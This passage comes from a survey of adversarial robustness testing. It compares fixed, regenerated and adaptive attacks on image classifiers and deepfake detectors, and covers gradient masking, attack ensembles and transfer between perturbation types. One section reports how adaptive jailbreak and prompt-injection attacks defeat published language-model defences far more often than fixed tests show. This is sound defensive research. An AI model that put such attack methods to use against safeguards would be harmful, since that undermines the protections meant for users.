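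Neither average is wrong. The average of the ratios weights each detector and attack equally, even if the attack rarely succeeded before training, while the ratio of the averages gives more weight to attacks that succeeded often. To know how many attacks get through, a reader needs the success rates before and after training, which Serrano and colleagues report.

### The larger study behind the benchmark

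Serrano and colleagues adapted their design from Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), *DUMB and DUMBer*. "DUMB" stands for dataset sources, model architecture and class balance, three ways an attacker's substitute model might differ from its target. DUMBer adds adversarially trained targets to an earlier study that had only ordinarily trained ones.

The tasks were to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, Marchiori and colleagues combined two image collections, three network designs, four class balances and ten ways of training, which gave 240 target models. Of the 13 attacks they used, six were simple changes such as noise, blurring or inverted colours, and the other seven needed a source model. The source models had no adversarial training, so these attacks were also fixed tests for the retrained models. In all, they ran about 130,000 evaluations.

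In 20.5% of these comparisons, the mitigation rate was negative, meaning that an attack succeeded more often after adversarial training than before. These negative rates averaged −36%, but 73% of them involved attacks that had initially succeeded against no more than a fifth of images. If an attack's success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the mitigation rate is −50%, although the attack succeeds on only one more image in a hundred. For the attacks that were most successful at first, the negative rates averaged only −2.7%.

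The mitigation rate was negative in roughly 25% of cases where the attacker's model had a different design from the target, and in roughly 12% of cases where the designs matched. Marchiori and colleagues report that only 1.6% of the negative results came from cases where everything matched, but such cases made up only one in 24 of the comparisons.

The two studies' success rates are not directly comparable because Marchiori and colleagues count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, whereas Serrano and colleagues count all attacked images.

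### When fresh perturbations are too weak

Making new perturbations for each model removes the advantage that the retrained model gets from reused ones. But if the attack is weak, a test with new perturbations can overstate robustness even more than a fixed test. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains why, using one-step attacks such as FGSM as an example.

One-step adversarial training trains a model to have a low loss on the images that a one-step attack produces. The model can achieve this by becoming robust or by gradient masking. In gradient masking, the loss surface curves so sharply around each training image that the attack's single gradient no longer points towards the harmful perturbations that remain nearby.

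The paper tested two Inception v3 networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/256. One had ordinary training. The other was Kurakin and colleagues' network, which had trained on a one-step attack towards the least likely class. Both mislabelled 22% of clean images. The table gives their error rates under several versions of the same attack:

| Attack | Ordinary network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
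|---|---|---|
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, computed on another undefended network | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| A small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

As expected, fresh perturbations caused many more errors in the ordinary network than perturbations reused from another network. The adversarially trained network made more errors on the reused ones, because the other network's gradients were more useful for finding harmful perturbations than its own. Adversarial training appears to have cut the error rate by 43 points when the attack takes one step from the original image, but by only 15 points when the attack takes a small random step first. Against the adversarially trained network, a random step followed by a gradient step caused more errors than two gradient steps.

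Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also unusually harmless to other networks, so its gradients had become less informative in general, and it had not simply memorised the look of the training attack. Its loss was not flat around each image, since its average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's.

Fixed perturbations taken from other, finished networks make a test too easy, but including some of them in training is a partial remedy, because the model being trained can't weaken perturbations that don't depend on its own gradients. Under the worst of several attacks transferred from other networks, this lowered Inception v3's error rate from 40.8% to about 34%, though it also reduced clean accuracy by one or two points. The result is encouraging for defense against black-box attacks, but the network still failed under stronger attacks computed on the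 network itself.

### A sudden collapse during training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training can work well and then fail abruptly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a strong version of PGD that takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
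|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 |

With a random start and a moderate step, FGSM training came within five points of PGD training and took 12 minutes instead of 69. With a larger step, or no random start, the network had no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting and suspect that it happens because the training examples cover too little of the threat model. For example, FGSM from the original image moves almost every pixel by the full budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

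The collapse happens partway through training, around the thirteenth pass through the data in an FGSM run that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes. Accuracy on the test images under ten-step PGD suddenly fell, while accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images. An experimenter who made fresh FGSM images for each version of the network would have seen its score improve just as its robustness disappeared.

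As a simple safeguard, Wong and colleagues run PGD on a small batch of training images throughout training and stop when accuracy drops. One FGSM-trained network stopped this way had 38.9% accuracy under PGD instead of zero, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

The collapse can't be detected from clean accuracy. The network that failed completely in the first row of the table was more accurate on clean images than two of the others. Serrano and colleagues report seeing no catastrophic overfitting, but they base this on clean performance. Checking for it would have required a many-step attack on the retrained detectors.

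### Attack ensembles

Experimenters can guard against a weak attack by running several different ones. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

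Using a variety of attacks helps because some models completely resist one or more of them, but at least one of the others usually works. Attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool a model on 50% of the images, and both fool it on 40%, together they fool it on 60%.

Every setting in AutoAttack is fixed in advance, so research groups can get comparable scores without tuning the attack to each model. This has made it the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that listed over 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper's method, AutoAE, automatically searches for a good combination of attacks, so researchers don't have to choose them by hand.

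Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack usually tests only one perturbation budget. A model that is more robust at the usual budget may be less robust at a larger one. When they varied the size of the perturbation, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the ranking under $\ell_2$, which limits the overall size of the change. On ImageNet, all ten models they ranked under $\ell_\infty$, which limits the change to each pixel, moved at least two places.

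They therefore use attacks that search for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. If a change of 5/255 fools a model, the model also fails at every larger budget, so one set of results gives its accuracy at all budgets. For each image, they record the smallest such change found by any attack in a large pool. They then build ensembles that need less computation than the full pool, repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack brings the results closest to those records per unit added.

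The ensembles were tested on 13 defences that had not been used to build them. Under $\ell_2$, they matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of these with 4,000 passes through the model, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under $\ell_\infty$, they matched or beat it on at most ten. Researchers can also use the ensembles to measure how far a quick test falls short of a thorough one, but only relative to the attacks in the pool. A model that masks its gradients from all of those attacks would still look robust.

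Ensembles also rely on a model behaving in a standard way. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation while they classify. Croce and colleagues ran adaptive tests on nine models of the last kind, choosing an attack to suit each defence. All nine scored lower than their developers had reported, and one fell from 51.0% to 3.7%.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of language models

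Researchers often test defences for language models with a fixed list of prompts. They mostly study jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for a user.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found a case in which the choice of test reversed the ranking of two defences. Both train a model to treat a prompt in the same way whether or not someone has added misleading material. One, BCT, trains on the model's written output, and the other, ACT, on its internal activity. The table gives the share of prompt injections that succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI:

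| Defence | Fixed test (%) | Adaptive test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 4.4 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 29.6 | 37.0 |

BCT looks almost seven times as good as ACT on the fixed test, but ACT did better once Shah and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against each defended model. The two columns use different sets of tasks, so the increase within each row is not purely an effect of the attacker. However, BCT was also ahead of ACT on the fixed tests as a whole for this model, so the reversal doesn't depend on one benchmark. Against the adaptive attacker, ACT did better on four of the five models, and BCT did better on Phi-4-reasoning, with some loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

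He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several published defences, including one based on training. They averaged the success rates of the strongest attack of each kind against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

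These averages come from different sets of test cases, however. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40 of them, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources. They chose those 40 because they were vulnerable, so part of the gap may reflect easier targets. Fixed-attack results on the same 40 cases would separate the effect of adapting the attacks from the effect of choosing vulnerable cases.

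Adaptive tests also usually allow more attempts, which makes undefended models look worse too. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, separated these effects for defences that need no training. They compared a fixed set of 300 jailbreak prompts with an attacker who had ten attempts at each of the same 300 requests, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked:

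| Model and defence | Fixed test (%) | Ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 34.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered defence | 9.7 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-reminder | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, spotlighting | 7.0 | 31.3 |

The layered defence adds instructions to the prompt and has the model check its own answer. Between the fixed test and the test allowing ten attempts, the attack success rate on Qwen rose by 35 points with the defence and by 40 points without it. The defence therefore lowered the success rate by slightly more percentage points against the persistent attacker than on the fixed test. However, it blocked only 39% of otherwise successful attacks when the attacker had ten attempts, compared with 71% on the fixed test. Whether the fixed test overstated the protection depends on which measure matters to the reader.

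Most of the rise came from extra attempts rather than from learning about the defence. In a sample of 100 requests to the undefended Qwen, the fixed prompts succeeded on 33, an attacker who never saw the model's replies succeeded on 70, and one who did succeeded on 72. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated a plain request many times.

Even so, the extra attempts changed how two defences compared on Llama. Spotlighting, which marks the user's text as data, and the self-reminder, which restates the model's safety duties, were indistinguishable on the fixed test. With ten attempts, spotlighting let through about twice as many requests as the self-reminder.

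Attacks that worked on one model also did poorly when reused on another. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each one once on Llama with the same defence. Only 7% worked. Fresh attacks with ten attempts beat the defences on Llama for 12% to 31% of requests. Because the fresh attacks had more attempts, reuse does not account for the whole difference.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. It reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

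### Why not always use adaptive tests?

Adaptive tests take more computation and are harder to standardise. Bayoumi and colleagues' eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. They consider this manageable for anyone deploying such a model, but the models were small and the attacker had only ten attempts. He and colleagues could run adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, fewer than a tenth of their total. With so few cases, a success rate near 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a smaller adaptive test may miss sizeable differences between defences.

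An adaptive test also depends on the skill and effort of whoever runs it. If the attack succeeds, the weakness is real, but if it fails, the attacker may not have tried hard enough. Developers testing their own defence have little reason to try their hardest. If every defence faces a different attack, the scores can't be ranked, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. Fixed and standard regenerated tests let other researchers repeat the result exactly.

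Repeating an adaptive test can also change which requests succeed. When Bayoumi and colleagues reran theirs on 100 requests with a new random seed, the total number of successes stayed the same, but about a quarter of the requests changed outcome. Totals from such a test can therefore be more reliable than lists of which requests a model resists.

These objections are reasons to use the less demanding tests for what they do well, but a fixed test still doesn't measure robustness. A fixed test can rule out a defence that fails even against old attacks, and it shows whether a model withstands examples already in circulation. Running a standard ensemble of attacks afresh on both the clean-trained and the retrained model then gives comparable scores. Defences that survive can go on to an adaptive test, with the same number of attempts against the undefended model. RobustBench follows part of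 this approach by listing two figures for each defence, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its accuracy.

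## How far does robustness to one perturbation carry over to another in classifiers?

An attacker who fails with one kind of perturbation can try another, such as bending a photograph instead of changing the brightness of its pixels. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* measures how well adversarial training against one kind protects a network against others. The researchers trained copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained each copy against a single attack and then tested it against all 32.

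The 32 attacks consist of five types of perturbation, each at six or seven budgets. Three types, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$, limit the changes to pixel values. The $\ell_2$ limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_1$ limit to the sum of their absolute values, so an $\ell_1$ attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels. The JPEG attack alters the frequency patterns that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels. The elastic attack moves pixels smoothly to nearby positions, as if stretching the image.

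Every attack pushes a photograph towards one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing just any misclassification, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under AutoAttack.

### Why the range of budgets decides the verdict

A budget of 16 means 16 brightness levels in an $\ell_\infty$ attack and a limit on displacement in an elastic one, so equal budgets don't mean equal difficulty. If elastic distortion were tested only at tiny budgets, almost every network would resist it, and robustness would seem to transfer. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same team, describes a network trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations that seemed to resist elastic distortion at small budgets but failed at large ones. Badly matched ranges can also cause the opposite error. When the team deliberately used such ranges in the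 first study, the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did over the full ranges.

The first study therefore sets two rules for choosing attack budgets. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate under attack as an ordinary network is on clean photographs. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce the accuracy even of a network trained against it, or distort the photographs enough to confuse people. The study also draws only conclusions that don't depend on how each attack's strength grows with its budget.

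Training on elastic distortion transfers badly. Networks trained with an elastic budget of 4 or more generally became more accurate against strong elastic attacks and less accurate against all the other types. Testing only elastic attacks would not have revealed these losses. The experimenters aren't confident that their elastic attack finds the worst distortions, so the gain against elastic attacks may be overstated, but the losses against other attacks don't depend on that.

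Training on $\ell_2$ perturbations transferred better than training on the more popular $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. At every budget where $\ell_\infty$ training helped, $\ell_2$ training gave slightly lower accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy against every other type.

### A score for attacks of unequal strength

To summarise such grids in one number, Kang and colleagues measure each attack against the best that adversarial training can do. Adversarial training accuracy, or $\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the highest accuracy under attack $A$ at budget $\varepsilon$ that any of their networks trained against $A$ achieved. The training budget may differ from the test budget. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the 100 ImageNet classes, the values are:

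| Budget (out of 255) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA (%) | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |

A model's unforeseen attack robustness, or UAR, compares its accuracies at six budgets with these values:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The six ATA values above add up to 362.8, so specialised networks average about 60% accuracy. An ordinary network had a UAR of 7.3 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so its six accuracies add up to about 26.5, an average of 4.4%. Even a specialised network usually has a UAR below 100, because a different network may have the highest accuracy at each budget.

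The UAR formula sums the accuracies and the ATAs before dividing, which avoids the problem with averaged ratios that distorted the mitigation rates of deepfake detectors. At the largest JPEG budget, the ATA is only 1.1%, so a model with 3.3% accuracy there would have a ratio of 300%, which could dominate an average of six ratios. In the UAR, those extra 2.2 points of accuracy raise the score by only 0.6.

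To make budgets comparable across attacks, Kang and colleagues choose the six budgets for each attack whose ATA values are closest to those for $\ell_\infty$. The match is imperfect, since a specialised network still has 64.7% accuracy against adversarial fog, one of their new attacks, at the largest budget.

mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks: $\ell_1$, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which overlays a striped texture. Developers may train on $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ perturbations but should use these six only for testing.

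| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR against $\ell_\infty$ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Robustness from training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations transfers to other attacks, since even the weaker of the two $\ell_\infty$ networks scores far above the ordinary one on the held-out attacks. But raising the training budget from 4 to 16 improved the score on $\ell_\infty$ attacks by 17 points and lowered the mUAR, the average score on held-out attacks, by almost 5. Anyone who tested only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would therefore choose the network that is less robust to the held-out attacks on average.

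The larger budget also reduced clean accuracy by 9.4 points, but that loss alone does not seem to explain the lower mUAR. The $\ell_2$ network lost nearly as much clean accuracy and still had the best mUAR of all the networks trained on a single attack that Kang and colleagues scored. It improved on every attack except fog, but still fell well short of the best networks trained on each attack, which score above 80 against that attack, and often above 90.

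### When one set of perturbations contains another

Robustness carries over most reliably when the training perturbations include the test perturbations. A photograph in these experiments has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by $\varepsilon$ produces a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\,\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ budget of 2,400 therefore includes every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation up to about 6, which covers three of the six $\ell_\infty$ test budgets. It also includes large changes to a few pixels, which an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16 excludes. This probably helps explain why the $\ell_2$ network scored 79.6 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the $\ell_\infty$ network with budget 16 scored only 60.0 against $\ell_2$ attacks.

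If no perturbation within a budget can fool a model, then no random perturbation within that budget can either, but a model that survives random noise can still be fooled by a worst-case perturbation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, compared training on random noise with adversarial training. The last two columns of the table give the average chance that an image stays correctly classified under random noise, counting only images that the network labels correctly without noise. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

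| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Noise up to 0.03 (%) | Noise up to 0.12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |

Adversarial training protected against noise of size 0.12, about four times the usual budget of 8/255. Noise training gave no protection against AutoAttack. A more elaborate version that concentrates on the most damaging random samples scored 33.5% under twenty-step PGD but also 0% under AutoAttack, so it appeared robust only because the PGD test was weak.

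The noise scores count only images that each network classifies correctly without noise, so the title's suggestion that resistance to noise comes for free needs qualifying. Multiplying the scores by clean accuracy gives a rough share of all images that each network labels correctly under noise. For noise up to 0.03, this share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the PGD-trained one, because the ordinary network classifies many more clean images correctly. For noise up to 0.12, the shares are about 45% and 80%, respectively. Adversarial training therefore helps with strong noise, but someone who expects only faint noise would do better without it.

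### Does training on natural changes protect against attacks?

Some experiments seem to contradict this one-way pattern. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, trained networks on six kinds of natural change that a camera might produce, such as blur, noise, a dark blot over part of the picture, or a slight warp. They set the strength of each change, and of an adversarial attack, so that an ordinary network lost 10 points of accuracy. Adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones on the natural changes, in some cases losing twice as much accuracy. Under the attack, networks trained on any one of the natural changes regained all 10 lost points on photographs of birds and cars, and 7 or 8 points on two other collections.

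Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, extended the comparison to six datasets. Adversarial training still failed against natural perturbations on the four datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as species of birds. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which each have only ten broad classes, it helped against some natural perturbations, but less than training on natural perturbations did.

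Gulshad and Smeulders' finding that training on natural changes protects against attacks is much weaker evidence than it appears, because their attack must have been extremely faint. It lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points, whereas an attack at the usual budget takes such a network's accuracy to zero. They report an average squared difference between original and altered images of 0.02 for the attack, 11.8 for Gaussian noise and 54.3 for the elastic warp. At a normal budget, AutoAttack defeated Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained network on every image.

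Neither paper states whether the experimenters reran the attack on each retrained network. If they reused images made against the ordinary network, the test makes any retrained network look more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on four natural changes together, lost only a quarter of a point of accuracy under the attack, compared with 10 points for the ordinary network. Either a weak attack or reused images could explain this result.

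The elastic warps in these two studies are also random, whereas the elastic attack on the ImageNet networks searches for the most harmful warp. It is therefore possible that training on random warps helps against other changes while training on the worst warps hurts.

Kang and colleagues test the same idea more rigorously, using new attacks at calibrated budgets. AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion photographs raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. More varied training images therefore protect somewhat against unfamiliar attacks, but much less than $\ell_2$ adversarial training, whose mUAR was 50.7. The comparison is rough because these networks were trained on all of ImageNet instead of the 100-class subset.

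### Why robustness to two kinds of perturbation can conflict

If neither set of perturbations contains the other, a model can be trained on both. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to several types of perturbation must involve a trade-off. The artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues used to explain the loss of clean accuracy shows how this can happen.

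The strong feature in that task matches the label (+1 or −1) in 95% of cases, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change every feature by up to 0.06, moves the mean of each of the 10,000 weak features from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label. An $\ell_1$ attacker whose absolute changes can total 2 could flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spreading that total evenly over the weak features would change each by only 0.0002.

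After the first attack, the positive examples have a strong feature of +1 in 95% of cases and weak features centred on −0.03. The negative examples have the same distribution after the second attack, which flips their strong feature, making it +1 in 95% of cases, and leaves their weak features centred on −0.03. No classifier can tell the two groups apart. A classifier that labels 70% of such inputs positive is right on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. The same holds with the labels reversed, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%.

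| What the classifier uses | Accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack | Accuracy under the $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Only the average of the weak features | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| Nothing (it always answers "+1") | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can defeat each attacker separately, but only by relying on the features that the other attacker controls. Real photographs contain more kinds of evidence than this, and the $\ell_2$ network's broad gains show that conflicts between real perturbation types are often partial.

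### Training on the average attack or the worst one

A trainer who wants robustness to $n$ types of perturbation, with permitted sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, can minimise either of two losses on each example:

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \qquad\qquad \text{worst: } \max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The average treats every attack type as equally likely. The worst case assumes the attacker picks the most harmful type for each example, and it equals Mądry and colleagues' objective with all the perturbation sets merged into one.

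In the artificial task, the three classifiers have similar average accuracies of 47.5%, 50% and 50%. In the worst case, the classifier that always gives the same answer does much better, because the other two almost always fail against one of the attackers. Averaging can therefore hide a near-complete failure against one attacker, and worst-case training can lose useful ability in order to prevent such a failure.

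Kang and colleagues tried the worst-case version on pairs of attacks. Training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations together achieved an mUAR of 50.9, compared with 50.7 for $\ell_2$ alone, and took twice the computation. With other pairs, it was often worse than training on one attack:

| Training | UAR against $\ell_\infty$ | UAR against the other attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ only | 59 | 87 ($\ell_1$) |
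| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 44 | 62 ($\ell_1$) |
| Elastic only | 31 | 91 (elastic) |
| $\ell_\infty$ and elastic | 69 | 43 (elastic) |

The elastic rows look like a real trade-off, with a gain on one attack and a loss on the other. In the $\ell_1$ rows, however, the network trained on $\ell_1$ alone did better on both attacks than the jointly trained network, so joint training failed to find a better network that exists. Poor results from training on several attacks may therefore come from difficult optimisation rather than a conflict between the perturbations.

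### Methods built for unseen attacks

Instead of listing more attacks, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, changed how the training attack limits itself. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation and $\lambda$ is a penalty on size. The attack enlarges a perturbation only while each extra unit of size raises the loss by at least $\lambda$. Images that the network classifies confidently therefore get large perturbations, and images that it already misclassifies get almost none.

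They argue that this should help because, under the penalty, the largest loss that any perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ can cause grows at a rate of about $\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ increases. An unfamiliar attack of size $\varepsilon'$ can therefore cause a loss of at most roughly the training loss plus $\lambda(\varepsilon'-\varepsilon)$, so a small $\lambda$ should keep losses under similar-sized attacks close to the training loss. When they measured the rate in finished networks, it averaged 0.38 for their own and between 0.63 and 1.65 for six others. The argument covers only perturbations of nearly the same $\ell_2$ size, and an elastic warp that people barely notice can be far larger.

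One study compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, adjusting the training budgets so that most had a clean accuracy near 80%. The unseen attacks were colour shifts, two kinds of warp, JPEG changes, random noise, blur, and changes to a few pixels.

| Training | $\ell_\infty$ (%) | $\ell_2$ (%) | Mean of seven unseen attacks (%) | LPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD | 53.4 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
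| $\ell_2$ PGD | 45.6 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 1.2 |
| Worst of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 48.7 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 1.7 |
| PAT | 43.2 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 5.1 |
| Size penalty | 48.1 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 1.5 |

PAT, an earlier method, limits perturbations by how much they change the activations in an image network's inner layers, which serves as an approximation of what people notice. The size penalty beat PAT by 5.9 points on the unseen attacks, and by 3.2 points on 100 ImageNet classes. Training on the worst of three pixel limits did no better on unseen attacks than training on $\ell_2$ alone, consistent with Kang and colleagues' results for joint training.

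The penalty improves transfer to the seven unseen attacks in the mean, but the mean leaves out LPA, shown in the last column. LPA is a strong attack that uses the same measure of perturbation size as PAT, and Azizmalayeri and Rohban group it with the training attacks. Their own network never trained on LPA, though, so it is also an unseen attack for that network, and it left only 1.5% accuracy. Including it would lower the network's average over unseen attacks to 48.6%.

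### Reading tests: one-type training and shared shortcuts

Text perturbations have no common measure of size, so transfer between them depends mainly on whether they work in a similar way. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a complete train-by-test table for RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading exams, with four perturbations. Its version of Jia and Liang's AddSent inserts two misleading sentences at random places in the passage, with fake answers taken from the wrong options. CharSwap swaps neighbouring letters in key words. Distractor extraction replaces the wrong options with phrases copied from the passage, and distractor generation replaces them with options written by a language model. People still answered 90% to 96% of a sample of the perturbed questions correctly.

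For each perturbation, Si and colleagues altered a quarter of the training questions and added them to the original set. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model, on the enlarged set. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the rows show what they added to the original training questions:

| Added to training | Clean | AddSent | CharSwap | Extracted options | Generated options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
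| Nothing | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| AddSent | 82.1 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| CharSwap | 81.5 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Extracted options | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 89.4 | 73.3 |
| Generated options | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 86.5 |
| All four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

In the four rows with one added perturbation, twelve tests used a different perturbation from the one added in training. The model got worse on eight of these tests, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. The four gains were all between perturbations that mislead the model with tempting wrong answers. The largest was 13.9 points, from training on extracted options and testing on AddSent. Spelling errors work differently, and training on the other perturbations did not help with them.

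Even these gains may not reflect better reading. The models trained on AddSent, extracted options and generated options all scored higher on their own perturbation than on clean questions, which suggests that the perturbation revealed the answer. Si and colleagues tested this for AddSent by inserting a sentence containing the question and the *correct* option. This should make a question easier, and the model with ordinary training scored 95.8%. The AddSent-trained model scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had apparently learned to reject whichever option the inserted sentence contained. The model trained on all four perturbations, which has the best scores in the table, scored 11.3%.

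The same shortcut could explain the largest transferred gain. Extracted options are wrong answers copied word for word from the passage, and AddSent copies a wrong option into the passage, so a model that learned to distrust any option appearing there word for word would do well on both. Si and colleagues suggest instead that training on extracted options makes the model rely less on matching text. Testing that model with the correct option inserted into the passage would help distinguish the two explanations, but they ran this check only on the AddSent and four-way models.

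Models trained and tested on only the four options, without the passage or the question, scored 39.8% on the original questions, 73.8% with extracted replacement options and 83.7% with generated ones. Guessing gives 25%. The replacement options must therefore differ from the correct ones in ways that are unrelated to the passage.

Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, reports a small gain on new examples. A contrast set consists of examples edited slightly so that the correct answer *changes*, so it tests whether a model notices differences that matter. Lin had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model, edit 3,000 sentence pairs. For example, a statement that followed from a sentence might now contradict it. Lin then trained ELECTRA-small on these pairs and 550,000 ordinary ones. Clean accuracy stayed at about 89%. Accuracy on the 3,000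 edited pairs rose from 83.2% to 90.6%, but these appear to be the same pairs used in training, so the gain may be memorisation.

On a second contrast set of 3,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. The retrained model corrected about 141 of the old model's errors and made about 52 new ones. By McNemar's test, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although a single training run can't show how much the result varies between runs. A language model also produced the second set, making the same six kinds of change to the answer, so the set tests new examples of a familiar task much more than a new kind of perturbation.

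### Malware: two attacks and no transfer either way

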